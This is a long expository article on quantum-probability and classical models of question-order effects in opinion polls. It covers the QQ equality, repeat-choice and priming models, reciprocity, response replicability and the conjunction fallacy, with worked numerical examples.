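In *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments*, David Kellen, Henrik Singmann and William Batchelder proposed a class of repeat-choice models to explain the equality. In the simplest model, each respondent has a fixed opinion on both questions and answers the first honestly. On the second question, a share *r* of respondents repeat their first answer, and the rest give their real opinion. Whether someone repeats their answer does not depend on their opinions or on the order of the questions.

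Here is an invented example in which 20% of respondents repeat:

| | Real opinions | Answers, A first | Answers, B first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 45% | 46% | 52% |
| Yes to A only | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Yes to B only | 35% | 28% | 28% |
| No to both | 15% | 22% | 16% |
| Matching answers | 60% | 68% | 68% |

The repeaters, who make up 20% of respondents, all give matching answers. So do 60% of the others, because their opinions match. The total is therefore 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.68 in either order. The order affects only how many repeaters say yes twice rather than no twice. Half of them say yes twice when A comes first, because half of all respondents favour A, and 80% do when B comes first.

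This model also predicts that the order does not change the share of people who say yes to A only, or the share who say yes to B only. When each question comes second, its "yes" share should move towards the other's by the same amount, *r* times the gap between them. In the example the gap is 30 points, so A rises from 50% to 56% and B falls from 80% to 74%.

The Clinton and Gore poll roughly fits this pattern, with a repeat rate of about one third. Clinton gained 6 points and Gore lost 9 when the question about each came second, and the changes in the two kinds of non-matching answer were small enough to be due to chance. The poll on racial hostility does not fit, because the "yes" share for each question rose when it came second, by 12 and 10 points, and simple repetition cannot raise both.

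A repeat-choice model restricted to satisfy the equality also failed to predict the size of order effects across surveys when Wang and colleagues tested it, according to Kang (2026) in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*. The model predicted effects proportional to the gap between the two questions, but the correlation in the data was only 0.04.

Kellen and colleagues argue that tests that treat all respondents as alike wrongly reject some classical models at non-negligible rates, though not necessarily the quantum one. This can happen in an invented population where half the people always give their own opinion and the other half answer the second question by repeating their first answer half the time. In the first group, 80% favour A and 40% favour B. In the second, 30% favour A and 50% favour B. Overall, 55% say yes to A and 45% to B when the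 question comes first, compared with 60% and 40% when it comes second. The gap widens, although people depart from their opinions only by repeating an answer. A correlation near zero is therefore weaker evidence against repetition than it appears.

However, the model cannot explain the racial hostility poll, even if it allows for differences between respondents. Within each group of repeaters, one question gains exactly what the other loses, so no mixture of groups can raise both.

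According to Kellen and colleagues, their models account for the whole set of surveys about as well as the quantum model does. Some of these models guarantee the equality, while others only make it very likely before the data are seen. The class is therefore broader than the version in the table, so evidence against that version does not refute the whole class.

### A model with three kinds of respondent

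Ozawa and Khrennikov's model of the Clinton and Gore poll, set out in *Modeling Combination of Question Order Effect, Response Replicability Effect, and QQ-Equality* (2020), can also produce the effects that repetition cannot. After the first answer, "keepers" leave their other opinion alone, "matchers" change it to agree with that answer, and "opposers" change it to the opposite. The mix below is a simpler illustration than Ozawa and Khrennikov's own, worked out from the published percentages, and uses only six of the twelve possible starting states:

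| Real opinions | Disposition | Share | Says yes to, Clinton first | Says yes to, Gore first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts both | Keeper | 48.9% | Both | Both |
| Trusts neither | Keeper | 21.4% | Neither | Neither |
| Trusts only Gore | Keeper | 17.8% | Gore | Gore |
| Trusts only Clinton | Keeper | 2.4% | Clinton | Clinton |
| Trusts only Gore | Matcher | 7.4% | Neither | Both |
| Trusts both | Opposer | 2.1% | Clinton | Gore |

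All eight percentages from this mix are within 0.1 points of those in the poll. When Clinton comes first, for example, 21.4% + 7.4% = 28.8% say no to both, compared with 28.9% in the poll. Fewer than one respondent in ten ever gives an answer that differs from their real opinion.

The equality holds because a matcher's two answers always agree and an opposer's never do, whichever question comes first. Matchers can raise one question's "yes" share by as much as they lower the other's, as repeaters do. Opposers change both "yes" shares by the same amount in the same direction. Together they can produce all four types of order effect that Moore described, including the additive effect in the racial hostility poll. But no mix of the three dispositions can fit the baseball poll, which violates the equality. Such a violation therefore counts against this model as it does against a projection model,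 whereas the three-state Markov model can fit any pair of polls.

The close fit is still not evidence for these dispositions. The equality leaves five percentages free to vary, and even this smaller mix has five adjustable shares, so the fit would have been just as close for many other polls that satisfy the equality. Nobody has shown independently that about 2% of respondents are opposers, or that a person who matches after a "yes" also matches after a "no".

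Ozawa and Khrennikov say that their model removes the order effect and recovers the "genuine" distribution of opinions. But that distribution depends on the mix of keepers, matchers and opposers, which cannot be determined from the poll. In the table, 51% of respondents trust both men. Another mix, with more matchers who have mixed opinions and fewer keepers who trust both or neither, fits the poll just as well, but only 41% trust both.

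### Priming

Costello and Watts derive the equality from memory. To add order effects to their noise model, they assume that cases a person has just recalled and counted remain active and are more likely to enter the next sample. If someone judges B and then A, each case in the second sample has a probability *s* × P(B) of coming from the cases just counted as B. Otherwise it comes from memory as a whole. The average estimate for A is then

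*s* × P(B) × P(A | B) + (1 − *s* × P(B)) × P(A)

where the probabilities already include the errors people make in reading their memories. This differs from the estimate for A alone by

*c* = *s* × P(B) × (P(A | B) − P(A)) = *s* × (P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B))

Swapping A and B does not change *c*, and neither does replacing both with their opposites. To get from estimates to yes-no answers, Costello and Watts assume that the chance of a "yes" is proportional to the estimated probability. In their calculation, a "yes" to the first question raises the chance of a second "yes" by *c*, and a "no" raises the chance of a second "no" by the same amount. The share of matching answers is therefore

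P(A) × P(B) + P(not A) × P(not B) + *c*

in either order. Suppose P(A) is 0.5, P(B) is 0.7 and *c* is 0.05. If A comes first, 37.5% say yes twice and 17.5% say no twice. If B comes first, the figures are 38.5% and 16.5%. Both pairs add up to 55%.

This derivation has a gap. The formula for the order effect assumes that judging B activates the cases of B, but the equality requires that answering "no" activates the cases of not-B. If the cases of B were active after either answer, the matching shares in the example would be 50% with A first and 52% with B first, and the equality would fail. If the active cases depend on the answer, the equality holds, but the overall change in "yes" answers to A is no longer *c*.

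The model also predicts too few matching answers if all respondents are alike. With the "yes" shares from the Clinton and Gore poll, it predicts matching answers from at most about 65% of respondents, but 78% gave them. Costello and Watts could solve this by letting people differ in what they remember about the two men, and the equality would still hold.

Unlike the quantum model, the priming model predicts the direction of an order effect. If a "yes" to B makes a "yes" to A more likely, then asking about B first should raise the overall share of "yes" answers to A. Costello and Watts tested their prediction on Wang and colleagues' data and found a correlation of 0.41 between predicted and observed order effects (p = 0.0004). In the 17 surveys with the largest order effects, the correlation was 0.71 (p = 0.0001).

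These correlations overstate the model's success. Costello and Watts calculated the predicted and observed effects partly from the same answers. If an unusually large number of people happen to say yes to both questions when B comes first, both effects increase, so sampling error alone would produce a positive correlation. The prediction also fails for one of the two questions in the best-known example. Of the people who had just called Clinton honest, 92% said the same of Gore, compared with 76% of those who were asked about Gore first. The model therefore predicts that asking about Clinton first will raise Gore's share, but it fell by 9 points.

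### Projections without complex numbers

A different objection is that the projection model itself requires little quantum theory. In *Are Quantum Models for Order Effects Quantum?*, Moreira and Wichert (2017) compared a projection model with complex amplitudes to one with only real numbers, using Moore's four polls as examples. They concluded that the two give the same results and that quantum interference plays no part in them. They recommend the simpler version to anyone who only wants predictions, and the quantum version to those who want to connect them to a broader theory.

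The derivation of the equality supports part of this argument, because every step also works with real numbers. The equality is therefore not evidence for complex amplitudes.

A real-valued projection model is not classical in the sense of using only ordinary probability, because it calculates probabilities by squaring lengths and its questions can be incompatible. Brody (2024), in *Yes, Prime Minister, question order does matter*, lists incompatible questions and complex amplitudes as the two features distinguishing quantum from classical probability. Moreira and Wichert's model has incompatible questions but no complex amplitudes. Only models such as Ozawa and Khrennikov's show that the equality can arise without either feature.

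Even within quantum theory, the equality doesn't require incompatible questions. Fuyama and colleagues point to quantum instruments that produce both order effects and the equality for two compatible questions. This is possible because answering changes the state by a rule other than projection. A poll can also satisfy the equality without following the simplest quantum rules. *Beyond-Quantum Modeling of Question Order Effects and Response Replicability in Psychological Measurements* (2015) represents each question as an elastic band that snaps at a random point. Those rules correspond to bands that are equally likely to snap anywhere. Under the paper's simplifying assumptions, the Clinton and Gore poll required two different bands, each more likely to snap in some places than others.

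Brody describes another case where the simplest projection models fail. The polling company Ipsos asked 2,158 British adults about national service after one of two sets of leading questions, taken from the television comedy *Yes, Prime Minister*. After questions about crime and discipline, 45% supported national service and 38% opposed it. After questions about war and weapons, 34% supported it and 48% opposed it. If each answer has a single axis in the same space, the most popular answer to a question cannot be more popular than the most popular answer to the previous one. In the first set, however, 52% said they were worried about young people without jobs, and 81% then said they were worried about teenage crime. Models with more dimensions are not subject to this limit but must still satisfy the equality.

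### Prediction in advance

Proponents of the quantum model reply that they predicted the equality, while their rivals built models to fit a known result. Wang and Busemeyer derived it as an "a priori, parameter-free, and precise prediction" in an article they submitted in May 2012. The test on 66 Pew surveys followed in 2014, and the classical models came after that. Vanderbilt University's page on the equality also stresses that quantum models predicted it.

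This point favours the quantum model, because a theorist who already knows about the equality can search through many classical models for one with the right symmetry. A repeat-choice model in which people repeat "yes" more often than "no", for instance, would usually violate the equality, whereas projection models always satisfy it. But the order of discovery does not affect which models the surveys exclude. The simple repeat-choice model also yields the equality without fitted parameters, and it would have made the same prediction if someone had published it first.

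Kang's audit shows how much symmetry classical repetition needs to satisfy the equality. If the repeat rate depends on the answer, the matching share differs between the two orders by the difference between the repeat rates times the gap between the questions' "yes" shares. Kang derived this to apply the equality to language models, and tested one small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, on 18 pairs of questions. For 17 of them, the model gave one option a probability above 99% in most of its answers. The same was true of 7 of the 8 pairs for which Kang told the model to answer as a survey respondent. Kang warns that such probabilities cannot stand in for the varied answers of a human sample, so whether they satisfy the equality is little evidence of how the answers arise.

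Kang's formula implies that the symmetry need not be exact in human polls. Suppose people repeat a "yes" 40% of the time and a "no" 20% of the time, and the two questions have "yes" shares of 50% and 75%. The matching shares would differ by the gap in repeat rates times the gap in "yes" shares, 0.20 × 0.25, or 5 points. A survey of 1,000 people would usually be too small to detect this violation. If the "yes" shares were 10 points apart, the violation would be only 2 points, which might not be detectable even in the pooled Pew surveys. The surveys therefore cannot distinguish projection models, which require exact equality, from repeat-choice models in which the equality is approximate.

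The advantage of having predicted the equality is also limited to projection models. *Incorporating episodic memory into quantum models of judgment and decision* (2025) cites the equality as a prediction that order effects generally satisfy, but argues that quantum modellers need more general instruments to explain why some people repeat their earlier answers. These instruments do not have to satisfy the equality, so a quantum modeller who adopts them has to choose ones that do, just as a classical modeller has to choose equal repeat rates.

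## What happens when the same question is asked again

Someone who has just called Clinton honest will presumably say so again if the pollster asks about Gore and then returns to Clinton. But if the order of the two questions affects the answers, a projection model predicts that some people will change their answer. The simplest version of the model, with a single axis for each answer, also predicts a symmetry between the two orders that real polls don't show.

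### Reciprocity

Suppose each answer has one axis, and the "yes" axes for questions A and B are an angle δ apart. After a "yes" to A, the state lies on the "A yes" axis, and its projection onto "B yes" has length cos δ. After a "yes" to B, the state lies on the "B yes" axis, and its projection onto "A yes" has the same length. Squaring the length gives

P(B yes | A yes) = P(A yes | B yes) = cos² δ

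Physicists call this the law of reciprocity. It also holds for complex amplitudes, because swapping the two vectors in an inner product replaces the result with its conjugate, which has the same magnitude.

Boyer-Kassem and colleagues took the law further. Call the probability above *p*. The chance of a "no" to B after a "yes" to A is then 1 − *p*, and by reciprocity so is the chance of a "yes" to A after a "no" to B. The chance of a "no" to A after a "no" to B must therefore be *p*, and one more use of reciprocity gives

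P(B yes | A yes) = P(A yes | B yes) = P(B no | A no) = P(A no | B no)

In the Clinton and Gore poll, with Clinton as question A, these four rates were 92%, 74%, 62% and 89%.

Boyer-Kassem and colleagues tested the requirement on the 72 data sets that Wang and colleagues had used for the QQ equality. They compared the four rates in each data set in six pairs, with a strict correction for multiple comparisons. At least one comparison failed in 65 data sets, and four or more failed in at least half of the 72. The seven data sets that passed showed no significant order effect, so a Bayesian model can account for them. The researchers concluded that single-axis models are either wrong or unnecessary. Elio Conte and colleagues' 2009 model of how people see ambiguous figures exists only in a single-axis version. It failed one of the six comparisons, though only 52 students were tested in one order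 and 64 in the other.

Busemeyer and Wang reply that single-axis models are "toy" models for drawing diagrams, and that serious models give each answer several dimensions, so reciprocity no longer follows. Suppose "A yes" is a line and "B yes" is a plane at 45 degrees to it. After a "yes" to A, the chance of a "yes" to B is one half. After a "yes" to B, the state may lie anywhere in the plane. If it lies at right angles to the line, the chance of a "yes" to A is zero.

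Boyer-Kassem and colleagues accept this but want an independent reason for the extra dimensions. When several states of a physical system give the same measured value, physicists can usually explain this by a symmetry and can separate the states, for example by switching on a magnetic field. A psychologist should likewise be able to say which finer beliefs the answer "honest" covers. If questions about those finer beliefs have single-axis answers, reciprocity should hold for those questions.

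Differences between people could supply such a reason. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues argue that reciprocity survives even if every respondent has a different angle δ, but their proof gives all respondents equal weight. In a poll, the rate after a "yes" to A comes only from people who said yes to A, and the rate after a "yes" to B comes from a different selection of people. A population can therefore break reciprocity even though each member obeys it. Imagine that 19% of respondents firmly trust only Gore and 3% firmly trust only Clinton. The other 78% have "yes" axes just 6 degrees apart, and their starting state lies 37 degrees from "Clinton yes" and 31 degrees from "Gore yes". Their answers would nearly match the poll:

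| Answers | Clinton first: model | Clinton first: poll | Gore first: model | Gore first: poll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 49.2% | 49.0% | 56.7% | 56.2% |
| Clinton yes, Gore no | 3.5% | 4.5% | 3.2% | 2.5% |
| Clinton no, Gore yes | 19.3% | 17.7% | 19.6% | 19.9% |
| No to both | 27.9% | 28.9% | 20.5% | 21.3% |

Jordan's lemma implies that, for two yes-no questions, a projection model with any number of dimensions predicts the same answers as some mix of people who each have a single axis per answer. The extra dimensions may therefore represent only differences between respondents, although the modeller still has to choose the mix.

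### Why an intervening question should change some answers

In a projection model, someone who hears question A twice in a row is certain to repeat the answer. An incompatible question in between removes that certainty. With single axes, a person who has said yes to A says yes to B with probability *p* and then returns to "A yes" with probability *p*. Alternatively, they say no to B with probability 1 − *p* and return to "A yes" with probability 1 − *p*. The chance of repeating the first answer is

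*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

Suppose people answer one question, then a second, then the first again, and *p* is the probability that someone who says yes to the first question also says yes to the second. In a two-dimensional quantum model, the probability of giving the same answer to the first question both times is *p*² + (1 − *p*)². This equals 1 only if *p* is 0 or 1, in which case the axes for the two questions coincide and the order makes no difference. If *p* is 0.9, the model predicts that 18% of people will change their answer.

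Khrennikov and colleagues (2014), including Busemeyer, turned this into a general objection to the quantum account in *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements*. They assumed response replicability, which means that people repeat their answer to a question even after answering another one, and that people would still do so if their starting states were slightly different. From this they proved that the two questions must be compatible, and so cannot show an order effect. Yet the questions about Clinton and Gore do show one, and they thought it would be "amazing" if people did not also repeat their answers to those questions, though they acknowledged that they had no systematic study to support this.

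The argument is not meant to cover every question. Someone who wants a chocolate bar may turn it down after being asked whether they want to lose weight. In perception experiments, people may judge the same faint signal differently from one trial to the next because they cannot tell that they have encountered it before. A more general description of measurement in physics, the positive-operator-valued measure, allows for such changes. Khrennikov and colleagues prove that it does not help with opinion polls, because any such measure that guarantees the same answer to an immediate repeat reduces to a projection.

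The obvious explanation for a repeated answer is that people remember what they said and do not want to contradict themselves. Khrennikov and colleagues respond that anyone who appeals to memory here must explain why memory does not interfere in the cases where quantum models succeed, and why psychologists need quantum theory at all if such ordinary explanations are good enough.

The theorem rules out perfect repetition, but a projection model can come close to it. In the invented population above, only 1.7% of respondents would change their answer about Clinton after a question about Gore, and a poll could easily miss so few. Jordan's lemma also gives a minimum for any poll that satisfies the QQ equality. Let *M* be the share of people who give matching answers, and let *u* and *v* be the fractions of them who say yes twice in one order and in the other. The share who change their answer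 when the first question returns must then be at least

2*M* × [1 − (√(*uv*) + √((1 − *u*)(1 − *v*)))²]

For the Clinton and Gore poll, this minimum is about 1.6%. The same formula works for non-matching answers, with *u* and *v* as the fractions who say yes only to A. In the racial hostility poll, about 19% of respondents gave non-matching answers. Of these, about 11% said yes only to the question about white people's hostility when it came first, and about 70% did when it came second. The formula then gives a minimum of about 14%, so if a pollster asked about white people, then black people, then white people again, at least one respondent in seven should change their answer. This pair of questions would test the projection model far better than the pair about Clinton and Gore.

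### The repeated-question experiment

In 2017 Busemeyer and Wang published an experiment on repeated questions with 325 people from Mechanical Turk. It used 12 pairs of issues that had produced order effects in earlier studies, such as approval of President Obama and satisfaction with the state of the country. Participants rated the first issue on a slider from 0 to 100, then the second, and then the first again. They also had to memorise a three-digit number during each of the first two ratings, to make the ratings harder to remember. When the first issue returned, participants were reminded that they had just thought about the other one and were asked for their opinion "AT THIS MOMENT".

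Many ratings changed. Busemeyer and Wang calculated the standard deviation of each person's changes across the 12 issues. It averaged about 10 points, but was below 3.5 for a quarter of the participants and above 15 for another quarter. They did not report what share of answers changed, and they did not ask anyone the same question twice in a row. They argued that an immediate repeat would involve a shorter delay and make the first rating easier to recall.

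Without an immediate repeat of the question, the experiment tests only half of the prediction, which is that answers change after an incompatible question and stay the same without one. Ratings on a slider also vary because few people can return it to exactly the same place. If each rating contained a random error with a standard deviation of 7 points, the changes between the two ratings would have a standard deviation of about 10 points, even if the intervening question had no effect. Busemeyer and Wang note that measurement error and the quantum model make different predictions for the immediate repeat.

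Busemeyer and Wang put more weight on a comparison between issues. Their quantum model for rating scales, which they developed to study public health announcements, predicts that the two ratings of A will agree less closely when A and B are less closely related. Across the 12 pairs, the squared correlation between the two ratings of A did tend to be higher when the squared correlation between A and B was higher (*r* = 0.86). They say that measurement error implies nothing about B. But measurement error could produce the same pattern if people rate some issues more carelessly than others, or hardly differ in their opinions on some issues, because both correlations would then be weak for those issues.

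There is better evidence that answering B had some influence. In 10 of the 12 pairs, B correlated more strongly with the second rating of A than with the first (p = 0.04). People seem to have moved their opinion of A towards the rating they had just given B, as they would in a classical model of anchoring and adjustment.

The slider results also provide little evidence about yes-no questions. Even for the least similar issues that Busemeyer and Wang considered, their model gives only a 10% chance that someone's second rating of A will fall on the other side of the midpoint from the first.

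Fuyama and colleagues wrote in 2025 that this was still the only experiment on response replicability, and that researchers disagreed about how to interpret it. *Incorporating episodic memory into quantum models of judgment and decision*, by Busemeyer, Ozawa, Pothos and Naotsugu Tsuchiya, calls the results controversial because the instructions told participants to reconsider their answers. It adds that there is "very scant evidence" even for the common assumption that people repeat an answer when the same question is asked twice in a row. A more decisive experiment would use yes-no questions, leave out the instruction to reconsider, and include both an immediate repeat and a repeat after an unrelated question.

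### The repair by quantum instruments

Ozawa and Khrennikov (2019), in *Application of Theory of Quantum Instruments to Psychology*, found a way to combine order effects with repeated answers. They gave up the assumption that answering a question projects the state, and used more general instruments instead. Their example has four basic states, one for each combination of yes-no opinions on A and B. A person answers with their current opinion, and their opinion on the other question then becomes the opposite of that answer:

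| Answer | Opinion on A afterwards | Opinion on B afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to A | Yes | No |
| No to A | No | Yes |
| Yes to B | No | Yes |
| No to B | Yes | No |

After the first answer, the two opinions are already opposites. Further questions don't change them, so the person repeats every answer. The order still matters because the first answer determines all the others. Suppose that 40% of people would say yes to both questions, 20% no to both, 15% yes only to A and 25% yes only to B. If A comes first, 55% say yes to A and then no to B. If B comes first, only the 35% who say no to B give that pair of answers.

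This model cannot describe a real poll, because nobody in it ever gives matching answers, but it does prove that quantum theory allows the combination. Ozawa and Khrennikov's later model of the Clinton and Gore poll, which includes keepers and matchers, is more realistic.

Irina Basieva and Khrennikov had already shown that the combination is impossible for the simplest instruments beyond projections. These instruments apply a single operation to the amplitudes for each answer. The instruments in the example merge different states. After saying no to A, someone who would have said no to both questions is in the same state as someone who would have said yes only to B. A single operation cannot merge states this way and also give the right probabilities.

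The repair changes the explanation of order effects, which the original account attributes to incompatible questions. In the example, the questions are compatible, and their order matters only because answering each one alters the opinion on the other. Fuyama and colleagues treat incompatibility and this effect of answering as two separate ways of being non-classical. They say the repaired model could be seen as restoring "mental realism", since a consistent joint distribution of opinions exists at every moment. But superposition then no longer helps to explain the answers. The calculation above uses only percentages of people with definite opinions. The later model needs nothing more, even if it starts from superpositions, as Busemeyer and his co-authors note in their 2025 article.

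### Models with memory

The same article compares that instrument model with two others that keep incompatible questions and add a memory of earlier answers.

One revised model, which Busemeyer proposed in 2023, has two types of respondent. When a question is repeated, some people judge it afresh, and the projection rules determine their answer. Others recall their first answer and repeat it. The two types differ only when a question is repeated, so the model makes the same predictions as the original for the first answers to A and B.

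The other model, which the article introduces, gives each person a belief state and a memory slot for each question, like the slots in Tull and Ozawa's nine-state classical model. If the slot already contains an answer, the person repeats it. Otherwise, the belief state determines the answer, which then goes into the slot.

| Model | Why order matters | Answer to A when it returns after B |
|---|---|---|
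| Projections only | The questions are incompatible | Some people change it |
| Instruments with definite opinions | Answering alters the other opinion | Everyone repeats it |
| Fresh judgement or copying | The questions are incompatible | Some of those who judge afresh change it |
| Memory slots | The questions are incompatible | Everyone repeats it |

In a model with memory slots, what people say can differ from what they believe. If the axes for A and B are 45 degrees apart, someone who says yes to A and then answers B will keep saying yes to A, although their belief state now favours neither yes nor no. The article describes this as remembering an earlier answer while starting to doubt it. Researchers could look for such doubt by asking people how confident they are when they repeat an answer.

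As the article presents it, the memory-slot model has a two-dimensional belief state, so each answer has a single axis. The model's answers to A and B must therefore obey reciprocity unless respondents differ in their axes, but most of the 72 data sets violate reciprocity. The memory is entirely classical, so quantum probability matters only when a person answers a question for the first time.

### What the repaired models still predict

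General instruments predict much less than projections do. Fuyama and colleagues point out that even instruments that give definite, repeatable answers can satisfy or violate the QQ equality. The equality fails in data they cite on how people interpret a short story, which rules out projections but not instruments. They propose limiting models of deliberate judgement to instruments that give the same answer when a question is repeated. This narrows the choice, but they base the restriction on how people seem to behave, so repeated answers would not count as a successful prediction of these models.

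The two memory models keep more of the original account's predictive power. Memory has no effect until a question is repeated, so both models still imply the QQ equality for the first two answers without any fitted parameters. However, they no longer make a distinctive prediction about the third answer. The memory-slot model predicts that nobody will change it. An experiment could easily refute this, but any theory in which people remember their answers and want to be consistent makes the same prediction.

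The model with two types of respondent can fit almost any result, because the modeller can choose the share who copy. If only 3% of respondents had changed their answer in the racial hostility example, where projections alone require at least 14%, the modeller could conclude that about four in five had copied their first answer. The result would contradict the model only if more than half of the respondents changed their answer, since *p*² + (1 − *p*)² is never less than one half.

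A separate measure of copying would make the prediction testable again. Researchers could ask people whether they remember their first answer, or fill the gap with enough other questions that most forget it. Among those who had forgotten, the 14% minimum would apply in full. The control group would need an equally long gap filled with unrelated questions, because people can also change their minds for other reasons while they wait.

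## The conjunction fallacy as interference

Quantum modellers also apply projections to single estimates that combine two descriptions. On their account, someone estimating the chance that a woman is both a feminist and a bank teller silently answers one question and then the other. The order can therefore matter even though the person gives only one number.

### The Linda problem

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known example of the conjunction fallacy in 1983. Their participants read about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants then ranked eight statements about her present life by probability. One was that she is a bank teller, and another was that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement.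 About 85% ranked the second statement as more probable than the first. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so this ranking breaks the rules of ordinary probability.

The effect is real. *Quantum-like models cannot account for the conjunction fallacy* (Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci, 2016) cites experiments in which it persisted when researchers changed the topic, gave the two statements to separate groups, or tried to prevent people from misunderstanding "and" or "probability". According to Costello and colleagues, more than 85% of people commit the fallacy with some combinations of descriptions, and fewer than 10% with others. The rate is highest when one description is likely and the other unlikely, as with Linda.

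Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people judge how closely Linda resembles a typical feminist or bank teller and report that as a probability. Other psychologists have proposed that people average the probabilities of the two descriptions, or that they respond to how strongly the evidence supports the added description. None of these explanations is generally accepted.

### Reaching "bank teller" through "feminist"

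Jerome Busemeyer, Emmanuel Pothos, Riccardo Franco and Jennifer Trueblood published the quantum explanation in 2011. They treat "Is Linda a feminist?" and "Is Linda a bank teller?" as incompatible questions, because people use different knowledge to answer each one and rarely think about the two together. They also assume that people judging whether Linda is both start with the more likely description.

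Two dimensions are enough to show how this works. Suppose that Linda's story puts the belief state 9 degrees to one side of the "feminist" axis, and that the "bank teller" axis lies 72 degrees to the other side. The state is then 81 degrees from "bank teller", and the squared cosines give these probabilities:

bank teller alone: cos² 81° = 0.024

feminist, then bank teller: cos² 9° × cos² 72° = 0.976 × 0.095 = 0.093

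The calculated probability of the combination is almost four times that of "bank teller" alone. The state is nearly at right angles to "bank teller", so projecting it there directly leaves very little of its length. Projecting it onto "feminist" first shortens it only slightly and brings it 9 degrees closer to "bank teller". In psychological terms, the story makes it hard to picture Linda in a bank, but once people think of her as a feminist, they find it easier to imagine her in various jobs.

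The same result follows from the interference term. The route to "bank teller" through "feminist" has amplitude 0.305, and the route through "not feminist" has amplitude −0.149. When the person judges "bank teller" alone, the model adds the amplitudes before squaring, and they partly cancel:

(0.305 − 0.149)² = 0.093 + 0.022 − 0.091 = 0.024

A fallacy occurs whenever the interference term is negative and larger than the probability of the second route, here 0.022.

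The explanation requires people to consider "feminist" before "bank teller". If they considered "bank teller" first, the combination would have a probability of 0.024 × 0.095, or 0.002, and there would be no fallacy. A projection can never lengthen the state, so the combination cannot be more probable than whichever description comes first. The questions must also be incompatible. If they were compatible, the probability of "bank teller" would be the sum of the probabilities of "feminist bank teller" and "bank teller but not feminist", so "feminist bank teller" could not be the more probable description.

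A classical model can produce the same numbers if considering one description changes how people think about the next. Suppose 2.4% of people would call Linda a bank teller if asked about that first. If asked first whether she is a feminist, 97.6% would say yes, and 9.5% of those would then call her a bank teller. These are ordinary probabilities for two different sequences of questions. Tull and Ozawa include the conjunction fallacy among the effects that even simple deterministic models of this kind can produce.

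### A test with explicit questions

The quantum account of Linda implies a question order effect. In the example, the share of people who call Linda a bank teller should rise from 2.4% when that question comes first to 11.5% when it follows the question about feminism. The size of the rise depends on the angles, but there must be some rise if there is a fallacy. A fallacy means that more people say yes to both questions than say yes to "bank teller" when it comes first, and everyone who says yes to both is included in the share who say yes to "bank teller" when it comes second.

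Boyer-Kassem and colleagues tested this by having students in France answer both questions explicitly, in one order or the other. They used four stories known to produce the fallacy. Besides Linda, the stories described Bill, a dull man who may be an accountant and may play jazz; Mr F., who may be over 55 and may have had a heart attack; and K., a Russian woman who may live in New York and may be an interpreter. Three experiments with 496, 302 and 354 students gave seven data sets. Students answered on paper for some sets and on computers for others, and were paid for some.

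All seven data sets violated reciprocity, which rules out models with a single axis for each answer. For models with more dimensions, Boyer-Kassem and colleagues looked for an order effect and checked the QQ equality. They concluded that at least three data sets refuted the quantum account, two because they showed no appreciable order effect and one because it violated the equality.

The first two cases are weak. For K. and for the paid version of Mr F., Boyer-Kassem and colleagues argued that any order effect was smaller than 10 percentage points. That margin is too wide, because the Linda example produces a fallacy with shifts of only 9 points in the answers to each question. The data also do not clearly rule out an effect larger than 10 points. A test of this type at the 5% level uses a 90% confidence interval, but their published formula gives a narrower 80% interval. The 90% intervals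 calculated from the published counts extend to about 11 points for K. and 12 for Mr F.

The evidence from the Linda story is much stronger:

| Answers | Unpaid, bank teller first | Unpaid, feminist first | Paid, bank teller first | Paid, feminist first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 4.2% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Feminist only | 51.5% | 30.5% | 67.1% | 53.7% |
| Bank teller only | 3.6% | 4.3% | 0.6% | 1.4% |
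| No to both | 40.7% | 62.6% | 31.6% | 42.2% |
| Matching answers | 44.9% | 65.2% | 32.3% | 44.9% |
| Students | 167 | 187 | 155 | 147 |

In the unpaid version, the share of matching answers differed by 20 points between the two orders, which clearly violates the QQ equality (p = 0.001 after correction for seven tests). The paid version showed a 13-point difference in the same direction, but it was significant only without the correction. The unpaid version also showed a large order effect, but not on the bank teller question, where the interference account needs one. The share of students who called Linda a feminist was 33% when that question came first and 56% when it came second. The share who called her a bank teller was about the same in both orders, at 8% when that question came first and 7% when it came second.

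The published counts also allow a more direct check of the account. It requires that more people say yes to both questions when the likelier one comes first than say yes to the less likely one when that comes first. The opposite happened in six of the seven data sets. For Bill on paper, 10% said he was an accountant and then that he played jazz, while 19% said he played jazz when that question came first. The exception was the paid Linda version, where four of 147 students said yes to both questions and two of 155 said yes to "bank teller" when it came first.

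### How far the test reaches

A defender of the quantum account can object that yes-no answers differ from probability estimates. Someone who puts "bank teller" at 10% and "feminist bank teller" at 20% commits the fallacy, but would sensibly answer no if asked whether each description is true. Busemeyer's team also told Boyer-Kassem and colleagues that, in their model, a person judging the combination settles the first part but only estimates the probability of the second. Requiring a yes-no answer to both parts may therefore change the task.

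This objection raises a problem, because quantum modellers use the same projections to predict yes-no answers in polls. If the projections give estimates for Linda but shares of "yes" answers for Clinton and Gore, modellers must explain how the two are related. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues argue that a model its proponents present as general should hold in both settings, though they leave open that it might work for some types of story or with a more general description of measurement.

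Estimates offer better support for a link between order and the fallacy. Yearsley and Trueblood's study of the 2016 American primaries found both conjunction fallacies and order effects, and Costello and Watts report that fallacy rates and order effects in these data were correlated across individuals. This correlation contradicts Boyer-Kassem and colleagues' broader claim that no explanation involving an order effect can work. Costello and Watts explain it with their priming model, however, so it does not favour quantum probability in particular.

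### Noise as a rival explanation

People can also commit the fallacy by making random errors. In the noise model, people misread some of the cases they remember, which pulls their average estimates towards 50%. Two estimates that are close together on average will often come out in the wrong order. This noise alone produces the fallacy less than half the time, because the average estimate for the combination is no higher than that for the single description. To explain the higher rate in the Linda problem, Costello and colleagues assume that people misread combinations slightly more often than single descriptions.

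Suppose that 5% of women like Linda in someone's memory are bank tellers and 4% are feminist bank tellers. With a misreading rate of 10% for single descriptions and 15% for combinations, the average estimates are

bank teller: 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.14

feminist bank teller: 0.85 × 0.04 + 0.15 × 0.96 = 0.18

and most people will commit the fallacy. Nothing about Linda has changed their beliefs, so even a Bayesian model can produce the fallacy if it allows errors in the estimates.

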